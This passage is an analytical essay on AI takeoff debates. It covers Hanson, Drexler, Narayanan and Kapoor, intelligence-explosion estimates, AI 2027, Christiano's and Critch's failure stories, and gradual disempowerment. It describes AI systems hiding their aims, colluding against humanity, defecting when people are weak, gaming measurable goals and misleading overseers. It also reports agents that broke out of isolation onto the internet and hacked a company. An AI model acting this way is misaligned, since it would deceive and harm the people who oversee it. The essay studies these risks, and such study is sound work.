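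This is an early version of the common-cause explanation, from an opponent. By 2016 Hanson was applying it to believers in a local explosion generally. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says they think a very powerful set of design ideas remains to be found, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. He also lists their evidence: people can do many mental tasks, they outcompeted other primates, those who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and they share many reasoning biases. He thought the resulting story resembled a super-villain comic-book plot.

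Hanson went further in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, saying that expecting a few huge breakthroughs goes with believing that intelligence is fundamentally simple. Something made of ten large pieces could be simple, but something made of 100,000 pieces could not. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2011 that there were about ten major insights, so Hanson described his opponent accurately on this point.

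Hanson also suggested that clever people find simplicity attractive because academics look for the simple essence of a subject. In his account, when they think of intelligence, they think of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have had a handful of better tools rather than 100,000. This may be true of some people, but it is not evidence for or against their view.

Hanson's diagnosis is limited evidence about why these beliefs cluster. It began with one person's writings, and Hanson said in the same comment that he still had little idea what Bostrom thought. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on how much each round of self-improvement yields, which is separate from whether a good design has few parts. Another reader in the thread suggested that economists could build one model that produced foom or no foom depending on its settings, and that both camps might accept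 the model and disagree only about the settings. If Hanson is right, they would disagree most about the setting for how much architecture matters.

His evidence that it matters little came partly from experience. He had worked in AI for nine years, until about twenty years before he wrote the 2014 post, and had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He also argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most progress comes from many small steps and little from a few large ones. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Citations to academic papers follow much the same pattern in every field, including mathematics, where people tend to imagine that a few great results account for most of the progress.

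Citations are a poor measure of how much an idea improves a machine. Hanson's experience also ended long before the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017 and the whole industry adopted. Byrnes credits it with much of the apparent gain in training efficiency. The transformer is good evidence that architecture can matter a great deal, but it also shows that a large discovery can spread before its discoverer gets a lasting lead, as Hanson would have expected. Hanson told AI Impacts that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

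### The forecast of centuries

Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. These forecasts were badly wrong, since AI already writes most of its makers' code.

The mistake is connected to Hanson's view of intelligence. In the 2019 interview, he explained how lumpiness affects timing. If human-level AI depends on a single discovery, and the average wait for it is two hundred years, the chance of it happening next year is about 0.5%, and the chance is the same the year after. If AI instead depends on many small steps, and the first half of them took seventy years, the rest will almost certainly not be finished within five. To estimate how far along the field was, Hanson relied on experienced researchers, who could compare the problems in their own area with those of twenty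 years earlier. He said this method works only while the problems, tools and people stay roughly the same.

They did not stay the same, and this weakens more than Hanson's predicted date. He used the field's past to argue both that AI would be slow and that architecture mattered little, and the past turned out to be a poor guide to AI's speed. Training one large model on a huge range of text also produced many abilities together, while his account suggests that people would build them separately.

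Hanson's failed forecast does much less to weaken his question about the rest of the world. When AI will match people is a separate issue from how far the leading project will be ahead of the next one, and several companies have reached broadly similar abilities with broadly similar methods. A field with many parts can also move quickly if enough people join it. J. Storrs Hall, an AI author who commented on Muehlhauser's post, had predicted that money and talent would flow into AI once it visibly worked, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. In 2016 he thought this was starting to happen. If Hall was right, Hanson underestimated how much effort the world would put into AI, and fast progress did not require a small project to outpace everyone else.

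### Drexler's services

At EA Global in 2018, the engineer K. Eric Drexler presented another way to divide up AI, called "comprehensive AI services". "Comprehensive" replaces the "general" in "artificial general intelligence". In his account, many systems provide services and together can eventually do any task, including developing new services, so no single system has to be able to do everything.

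A hospital that wants to read a new kind of scan could, for example, use one service to turn its request into a specification, a second to train a model, a third to test the model, and a fourth to monitor it in use. The resulting program reads scans and does not need the ability to learn other jobs, because the learning took place elsewhere.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, allows for fast progress and calls the automation of research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. In his account, the improvement happens across many tools and organizations, with no special role for a self-improving agent. Such agents may still appear, but probably in a world that already has services at a superintelligent level, where they would have trouble gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Drexler still warns that these services could help malicious people or make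 dangerous agents easier to build.

Hanson welcomed the report in a 2019 post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, and explained how it differed from his own argument. He had argued that innovations are rarely lumpy, while Drexler was arguing that tasks need not be lumpy. Either claim could be true without the other, since one great discovery could improve thousands of separate services, and thousands of small discoveries could be combined in one giant system.

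The critics Hanson quotes think the giant system would outperform a collection of services. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that training one system to do a whole job has repeatedly worked better than assembling it from designed pieces. Shah agreed that services would probably come first, but expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build it. Another critic said that if many services need similar abilities, merging them would be more efficient. The software engineer Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people check each smaller task before the services carry it out. He said the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, which could tempt someone to use an agent instead.

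Large language models have supported the critics on one point, since a single model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions. Drexler reasonably answers that a service can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow job. A translator needs to understand medicine to translate a medical textbook, but does not need to treat patients. His model therefore depends less than Hanson's on intelligence having many parts, and more on companies continuing to give their systems narrow jobs.

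Hanson replies to the critics with an argument from the economics of firms. Most economists today do not think unregulated firms would become huge, though Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise to buy it from someone else. Hanson expects AI systems to face the same choice. However, firms stay small partly because people are difficult to manage, and a system that can copy itself and share all its knowledge might have less of that difficulty.

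### Narayanan and Kapoor on power and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, mainly because of obstacles outside the technology itself. Better methods have to become useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to adapt. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line.

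Their essay also distinguishes intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people owe most of their power to knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. Law, access or time often limits what AI can do, so a system cannot remove these limits by redesigning itself. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where the hard part is often a clinical trial that takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published later in 2025, repeats their prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction bears directly on the possibility of a decisive strike.

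Someone who holds the compact view can reply that how much power a tool gives depends on the mind using it. A chimpanzee in a university library gains very little power. If AI systems can use every tool that people use, and invent better ones, the distinction between intelligence and power becomes less reassuring. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, focuses its reply on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand their road tests all at once. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data today's systems need, and a better learner would need less.

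The two sides also disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The size of the gap depends largely on what counts as use. The AI Futures Project's better argument is that hospitals hardly matter to its scenario. AI companies face little regulation of their research and are unusually good at using their own models, so self-improvement could advance far before most of the economy had adapted.

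A strike would not have to wait for adoption either, since an AI system could attack a hospital that had refused to buy one. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this danger separately, arguing that people can keep AI under control even if its goals do not match theirs. They say their economic and safety arguments overlap little beyond a few basic premises, such as that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. A reader can consistently accept one argument and reject the other.

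Yet they also describe their position and its rival as "worldviews", whose assumptions, vocabulary and readings of the evidence reinforce one another. They think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than slightly wrong. Such reinforcement would make beliefs cluster without any single belief underlying the rest.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) separated four things that people often expect to arrive together: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others. He also noted that "self-improvement" can range from a program trying small changes to its design and keeping those that work, a technique researchers have used for years, to AI replacing the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas go into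 improving it. The second case raises Hanson's question again, because a company that automates only its own staff would still have to outpace the rest of the world.

Narayanan was more cautious about self-improvement in the keynote than he and Kapoor had been a year earlier. In the 2025 guide, they applied their framework even to a world with self-improving AI, although they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In the keynote, he said the framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern of the past. Their evidence about how close this is comes from a small test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. That August, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor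 concluded that agents were not yet capable of this kind of work. Two papers is a very small sample, and the result applies only to the agents of mid-2026.

If one company fully automated its AI research next year, the three positions would predict different results. Hanson would expect no takeover if the company's rivals had nearly the same tools. Drexler would expect very fast progress, shared among many services and suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect better models, but they would still expect hospitals, courts and factories to take decades to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on intelligence having many parts. If someone found a simple core of intelligence, Hanson would have to give up much of his case, while they could still point out that a clinical trial takes ten years.

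## Fast progress without a small hidden project or a single winner

Some people expect explosive progress in AI even though they think each improvement takes a great deal of work, because they expect AI systems to do that work. A company that could run millions of artificial researchers could make a very large number of separate improvements in a short time, so it would not need to discover a simple core of intelligence.

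In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, so progress accelerates without more hardware. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Automation of this research is well under way but incomplete. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026. In August, they completed 26% of research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

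### A workforce of millions

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a full working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is enough for the work of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while companies like OpenAI now employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues assume AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

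Even a workforce that large might not speed up progress for long, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The returns to research effort, written *r*, are roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the research workforce doubles once. After full automation, better software also enlarges the workforce, since the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones.

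If *r* is exactly 1, doubling the workforce doubles the quality of the software, which doubles the workforce again, and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, each round yields less than the last and progress fades. If *r* is above 1, each round yields more than the last, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

Chan and colleagues take their central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, from work by Ho and Whitfill on three fields of AI research. The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range lies entirely above 1.

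Central estimates suggest that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. On the average estimate, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so the second would take 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine would take about 17 months. Training would then be 512 times as efficient as at the start, and software would be improving ten times as fast as it does now. Five weeks would bring about as much improvement as a whole year currently does. If each doubling instead took 31% longer than the last, the ninth alone would take more than three years.

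Much of this explosion would look unremarkable. The first five of its nine doublings would take 14 months and the last four about three months, compared with about 40 months for all nine at today's steady pace. The takeoff would last a year or two if measured from the start of full automation, but would seem to take months to someone who noticed only the end.

The speed also depends on the individual values of the two quantities whose ratio is *r*. The averages in this example imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and that each doubling of software quality makes further progress about twice as hard. The figure of 2.6 is surprising because people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's discoveries. In the standard economic model, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), twice as many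 researchers are at most twice as productive. With that limit and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

The figure may be high because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit people with gains that came from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this could inflate estimates of *r*, but they also give reasons the estimates could be too low, such as leaving out improvements developers make after a model's main training run.

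### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues describe four frictions, and *r* already includes the first, diminishing returns. The other three are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and processes that take a long time no matter how many researchers there are. Any of these three could stop the acceleration even if *r* is above 1.

How much computing power would limit progress is the least settled question. Researchers have to test their ideas for better training methods. If small tests predict what will work in the largest models, a fixed stock of chips can support many of them. But if useful tests have to grow along with the largest models, millions of AI researchers will be waiting for the same machines. The limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible in that case. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because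 it makes the tests and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far such extrapolation will work.

Data is a smaller problem for AI research than for many other fields. An AI system can change training code, run it and see whether the result improved, while in biology it may have to wait for an experiment on living cells.

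There is little evidence about tasks that resist automation, but even a small share of them could limit the speedup. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and the rest had to wait for them, infinitely fast AI systems could speed up the whole process only tenfold. The last friction includes training runs, which can take three months or more.

### How long each round takes

Ord concentrates on this last problem. He uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Many mathematical models leave it out and treat improvement as continuous. As in Bostrom's case of falling difficulty, the formula therefore reaches infinity on paper, which in the 17-month example happens after about 19 months. Ord shows what could change the curve much earlier.

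If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into 19 months, so growth cannot reach infinity, however much each round adds. It can still be faster than exponential, with the growth rate rising over time. Ord considers this the default result when gains grow quickly but rounds cannot become arbitrarily short.

For example, suppose each round requires a three-month training run. If each round only doubles the quality of the software, quality doubles at most once every three months, which is 1.5 times as fast as today's rate of once every 4.5 months. If each round multiplies quality by 16, that is four doublings in three months, or about one every three weeks. So a fast explosion is still possible with long training runs, but only if each run brings a large gain.

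Rounds of improvement vary greatly in length. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and designing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same. He thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases, in which growth speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, settles into a very fast exponential, and then levels off as it approaches some limit.

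This also limits how much anyone can learn from an estimate of *r*. Whether growth would head toward infinity depends on how returns behave over the whole explosion, and a measurement covers only part of it. High returns now are some evidence of more acceleration to come, but not proof. (Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, so values in the two papers are not comparable.) His argument offers little reassurance about safety, because if AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration stopped there, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

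### Two separate reasons to expect speed

This route to a fast takeoff is nearly the reverse of Byrnes's, in which little work remains once somebody finds the right method. In the example above, each doubling of quality makes the next about twice as hard. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises, and the takeoff is fast only because effort rises more.

A person can therefore agree with Hanson that intelligence has thousands of parts and still expect a software intelligence explosion, because millions of AI researchers could work on those parts at once.

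The two routes also differ in who could start the takeoff. In Byrnes's scenario, it could be a small, unknown group. An automated workforce of millions needs enormous data centers, which only a few companies and governments can afford. Such a project would be hard to hide altogether, though a company could hide how far its automation had gone.

So people believe in a fast takeoff for at least two separate reasons, and we can't tell from that belief alone whether someone thinks intelligence is compact. A survey that covered only speed would put Byrnes and many believers in a software intelligence explosion in the same group. This weakens the explanation that one view of intelligence lies behind all three beliefs, though the compact view could still explain why some people hold all three.

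### What happens to a short lead

Acceleration can make a small lead more valuable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader's ratio to the others increases. He thinks the worst case is a sudden leap that lets whoever discovers it find all the other improvements first.

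Suppose two companies both follow the 17-month example, but one starts two months later. When the follower starts, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as good as the follower's. By the time the leader's progress is ten times as fast as today, its software is more than seven times as good, although the follower is still only two months behind. Ord also thinks self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

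His phases also suggest that the leader's advantage stops increasing once growth settles into a steady exponential. If both companies then level off near the same limit, the follower catches up within about two months, so the leader would have only a short time to use its greatest advantage. But a company that stalled at a lower level might never catch up.

Copying could keep the companies closer together. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. But during an intelligence explosion, a company might keep its best models for its own research, which would prevent rivals from training on their output. Rivals would then depend on espionage, departing employees or making the same discoveries themselves.

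### *AI 2027* and its two leading systems

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that combines an explosion of this kind with close competition. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that code better than any person in March 2027 and superintelligence by December. In September it runs 300,000 copies of its best model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Multiplying those numbers gives the equivalent of 15 million researchers, but the copies speed up the improvement of the company's methods only about 50-fold, because they have too few chips for their experiments.

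OpenBrain's American rivals begin three to nine months behind. DeepCent, a Chinese company, receives one of OpenBrain's models when Chinese spies steal it in February 2027. In August DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain is then improving its methods at 25 times the normal rate, so those two months equal about four years of ordinary progress. OpenBrain also has 20% of the world's computing power for AI, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

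In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, OpenBrain's AI waits to seize power because a coup in late 2027 might fail while people can still switch it off. Meanwhile, it gives excellent advice, lobbies officials and gradually gains control of more of the economy and the military. According to *AI 2027*, the story would work even if the AI were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

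The Chinese system has different goals, but in 2028 it makes a deal with the American one against humanity. AI 2027 suggests that the two could enforce this deal by designing a joint successor to replace them both. Meanwhile, each country builds special zones full of automated factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

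The scenario therefore includes a fast takeoff, a decisive strike and a single power at the end. But that power comes from a deal between two rivals, and the strike comes about two and a half years after superintelligence, once there are robots to run the economy.

AI 2027 does not present this as the only likely course. Its five authors thought in 2025 that the step from AI that mostly does an engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything could plausibly take five times as long as in their scenario, or a fifth of the time. Thomas Larsen, one of the five, now recommends a slowdown that makes sense only if a single winner is avoidable. Axios reports that under his plan, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and check that the others were doing the same.

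### Whether defenders would have the same tools

Buterin replied to the AI 2027 scenario in July 2025, accepting its speed for the sake of argument but disputing the final attack. His main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike abilities while everyone else's defenses hardly change, even though it also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. His reply and the discussion that followed are in Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

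For biological weapons, Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling infected people immediately could cut it another threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold. A measles patient typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so measles would either barely spread or die out. An engineered disease could be worse, and Buterin accepts that filters would not stop tiny killer drones. He claims that defenses could make a clean victory unlikely, and that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

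He expects computer security to favor defenders eventually, because programmers could use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He proposes that people guard against manipulation by having their own AI systems check what they read and hear. A slightly weaker system could still help a person resist a stronger one.

Yudkowsky responded that defenses that could exist often do not. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This is a good objection to relying on progress alone, because someone also has to pay for the air filters and install them in time.

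Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war. But he doubted that the second-strongest AI would be available to defend people. He expected leading companies to merge with their competitors or crush them, and he thought rivals probably couldn't resist a company with a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He thought this unlikely too, because he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

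The AI researcher Abram Demski added that even hundreds of companies might not help, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. If those systems were untrustworthy and allied with each other, they could give people poor defenses.

This makes the number of leading projects less important than whether their AI systems would cooperate against people. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that gives some reason for concern. OpenAI tested the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 of its AI agents and meant them to work in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because these agents all came from one company, the incident is weaker evidence about rival systems with different goals.

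Two other commenters on Buterin's reply disagreed about whether people could get such rivals to report one another. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked why an untrustworthy AI would not make a deal with people instead and report the others. People can offer it payment that courts will enforce, while an AI plotting to break the law cannot promise as credibly. Lukas Finnveden agreed that such offers were worth trying, but doubted that people would credibly offer a large enough share of future resources. He also thought people might eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth.

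Buterin's position depends on there being several capable projects. He thinks defense is unrealistic if one project gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up, so he wants AI capabilities to spread. He can accept a fast takeoff and still doubt that a decisive strike would work, but he would probably expect it to work if there were a single winner. His reasoning links belief in a single winner directly to belief in a decisive strike, whatever he thinks about the nature of intelligence.

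### Slow factories and slow decisions

Software can improve much faster than factories can multiply. Davidson argued against Kokotajlo that a six-month lead might matter little if it takes years to build the physical equipment for a takeover. The figures in *AI 2027* support him to some extent. Its robot economy would double in about a year on its own. At that rate, if two projects started from the same base six months apart, the leader would have only about 1.4 times as many factories as its rival, even if its software were many times better.

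Slow physical production makes it harder to replace the human economy, but it helps less against attacks that need few factories. A cyberattack can spread in hours. Chan and colleagues point out that biological viruses copy themselves, while somebody has to manufacture each dose of a vaccine, transport it and give it to a patient. Slow production can therefore also delay people's defenses against a biological attack. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defense to keep pace more easily in computer security, where AI can speed up both.

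Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts very fast progress that doesn't depend on a single AI. The argument is again about labor. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends could increase the number of AIs doing research 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, the paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

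They expect this progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while drug development would still have to wait for experiments. People and institutions would not speed up at the same rate. For example, if the events since 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

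The paper explicitly rejects the view that the future depends only on whether people can align AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intend. It counts an AI takeover as one serious danger among several, along with a takeover by whoever controls the AI. It argues that governments can help prevent a single winner by keeping data centers and the chip supply spread across democratic countries and the best AI available to many parties. It recommends doing this before the explosion begins, because a government that needs two years to pass a law could miss an entire 17-month takeoff.

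## A single winner or a takeover without fast progress

A project could also pull far ahead without an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued this in a 2019 essay on gradual, or "soft", takeoff. Many people who cited Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with so many companies and countries involved that none could dominate. Kokotajlo accepted the speed for the sake of argument but still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world.

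### How secrecy could replace speed

Kokotajlo measured military power with the chess rating system, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of games. He guessed that Germany in 1939 had an advantage that large over the world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals. But if progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead will represent as much progress as 30 years at the old speed, and if it becomes a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months will.

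A project could get such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, which is the step Hanson finds so implausible. Suppose ten companies each make 10 discoveries a year, and all but one publish everything they discover. If that one publishes nothing, after three years it can use all 300 discoveries, although it made only 30 of them, while each of the others can use 270.

The company has to keep its secrets and pay its bills in the meantime. Kokotajlo doubted that spying would speed up as much as research, because companies would still consist of people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

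In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut the lead to six months. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months is worth 5 to 50 years at that earlier pace. By his own standard, the leader needs a lead worth 30 of those years, so six months is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast, which is in the upper half of his range.

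Christiano replied, much as Hanson does, that secrecy costs a project revenue. Kokotajlo came to see this as a strong objection. In an economy growing that fast, investors who could afford the leading project one year might be poor compared with others a few years later, and the project's lead would shrink along with its share of the funding. He suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole AI economy to pay for one secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

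The 30-year figure also comes from comparing great powers. Another commenter pointed out that a project's spending of a billion dollars a year is only about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies. A third commenter pointed out that the United States suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan against opponents whose serious weapons came mostly from a war that had ended in 1989. Kokotajlo was not sure what to conclude from that.

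He later reviewed his own essay and decided its core argument failed. He still thought a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage, but he now saw "a strong automatic force" against it when many projects share in the progress.

Suppose a follower is one year behind when new AI tools, which anyone can buy, make everyone's research ten times as fast. The follower can now do that year of work in about five weeks. The leader has as many extra discoveries as before, but far less time to use them. Its lead would stay a year long only if each company's speed depended on its own private AI, as in a software intelligence explosion, but that is the feedback inside a single project that Kokotajlo had hoped to do without.

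### A strike by people with an obedient AI

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the AI obeys its makers, unlike in the usual takeover story. In this view, the first state or company to build superintelligence uses it to invent weapons, such as missile defenses or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces. That state or company can then shut down every other AI program by force or threat.

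People who hold the doctrine expect automated AI research to speed up progress and widen even a small lead. They accept a fast takeoff and a single winner, and they think a decisive strike would be possible, but their scenario doesn't include an AI with goals of its own. They can hold all these beliefs without the compact view, because they expect the speed to come from automated research.

Some of them want a coalition of democracies allied with the United States to stay ahead and use diplomatic pressure, rather than a strike, to stop other countries from building such systems. Amadori and colleagues point out that the winner might not stay democratic for long, since an engineer could hide a backdoor in the AI and whoever controlled it could stage a coup. They also warn that a government that believes in the doctrine might take extreme measures against its rivals before anyone has a superintelligence.

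The categories are loose. *The Three Main Doctrines* cites one essay by Dario Amodei as an example of both the dominance doctrine and the "replacement doctrine", in which AI does much of people's work but states and markets remain. Amodei may hold parts of both.

### Many AI systems and a sudden end

Christiano expected gradual progress and many AI systems, but still feared that people would lose control. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could happen.

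One of Christiano's scenarios starts with the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. If a police force uses AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, the AI may discourage complaints because that works better than preventing crime. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their AI advisers mislead them about what the money achieves. People do get richer for a while, and Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

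The other way ends abruptly. Training tries a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because it gains influence by pleasing its trainers. Such systems cooperate as long as people could recover from a rebellion. Then a war or a serious cyberattack leaves society vulnerable, and a few of them stop cooperating. This makes the crisis worse, more systems fail or defect, and people cannot regain control.

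This is in effect a decisive strike after slow progress, carried out by many systems that may never have agreed on a plan. Some readers thought the story involved no violence. In a comment, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording obscured the role of robot armies, since by then any effective army would consist of robots. Christiano does include a version in which military leaders give an order and their forces ignore it.

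In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano compared the AI systems to employees who become far more powerful than their employers once people have delegated the world's work to 100 billion of them. People could no longer undo the arrangement, because almost everyone doing the world's work would oppose undoing it.

*What failure looks like* also shows how much this picture depends on speed. Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, he would expect something more like the stereotype of one powerful AI that surprises its makers. AI would have no time to spread through the economy, and the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. This is the reverse of Bostrom's argument from speed to a single winner, and it also doesn't depend on any view about the nature of intelligence.

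Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, went further in separating the two questions. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes both slow and fast scenarios, all involving many powerful actors. In the slow ones, companies buy software that can do a manager's job. The companies that automate fastest outcompete the rest, and soon mines, builders and factories trade mostly with one another, too fast for any regulator to follow. Goods become very cheap. By the time people realize that this "production web" no longer serves them, it is too well defended to stop, and it eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen people need.

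Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies. Both versions ended as the original did. He compared this with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. Similarly, fixing one company's AI might change little if competition keeps pushing the others forward.

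The events in his fast stories take only minutes or months. In one, two countries set their weapons to retaliate automatically, and a false alarm kills everyone. In another, automated trading organizations go from their first deals to covering the Earth with factories in less than two years, and the three largest divide the planet among themselves to avoid a fight.

A commenter asked Critch why a fully automated company that did what its shareholders wanted would ever use its resources against them. Competition alone can't easily explain this, since an obedient company can be just as automated and efficient as the others. The companies in Critch's stories have drifted away from what their owners want, so the stories depend on some failure of alignment as well as competition. But a company that obeyed its shareholders would still protect only people who own shares.

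### Losing control with no strike at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that economies and states serve people as well as they do in large part because they need people's work and taxes. For more than a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labor, and governments rely on their citizens as taxpayers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies stop needing workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters.

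If the government paid everyone an income, it would keep people from starving, but it would also make them depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction, even if every AI system follows its instructions and none tries to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and without a single defining event.

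Someone who holds this position can reject all three beliefs (fast takeoff, a single winner and a decisive strike) and still be as worried as Yudkowsky.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include every kind of feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow the decline. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, because people have often organized against new technologies or redirected them. He also expects that fear of superintelligence could cause great upheaval before anyone builds it, much as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank.

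Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they expect countries that hold back to fall behind. This explains why opposition might lose, but not why it would be too weak to change the course of events. Jedlička's criticism makes the smooth decline less likely, but his alternatives include major social conflict.

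### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

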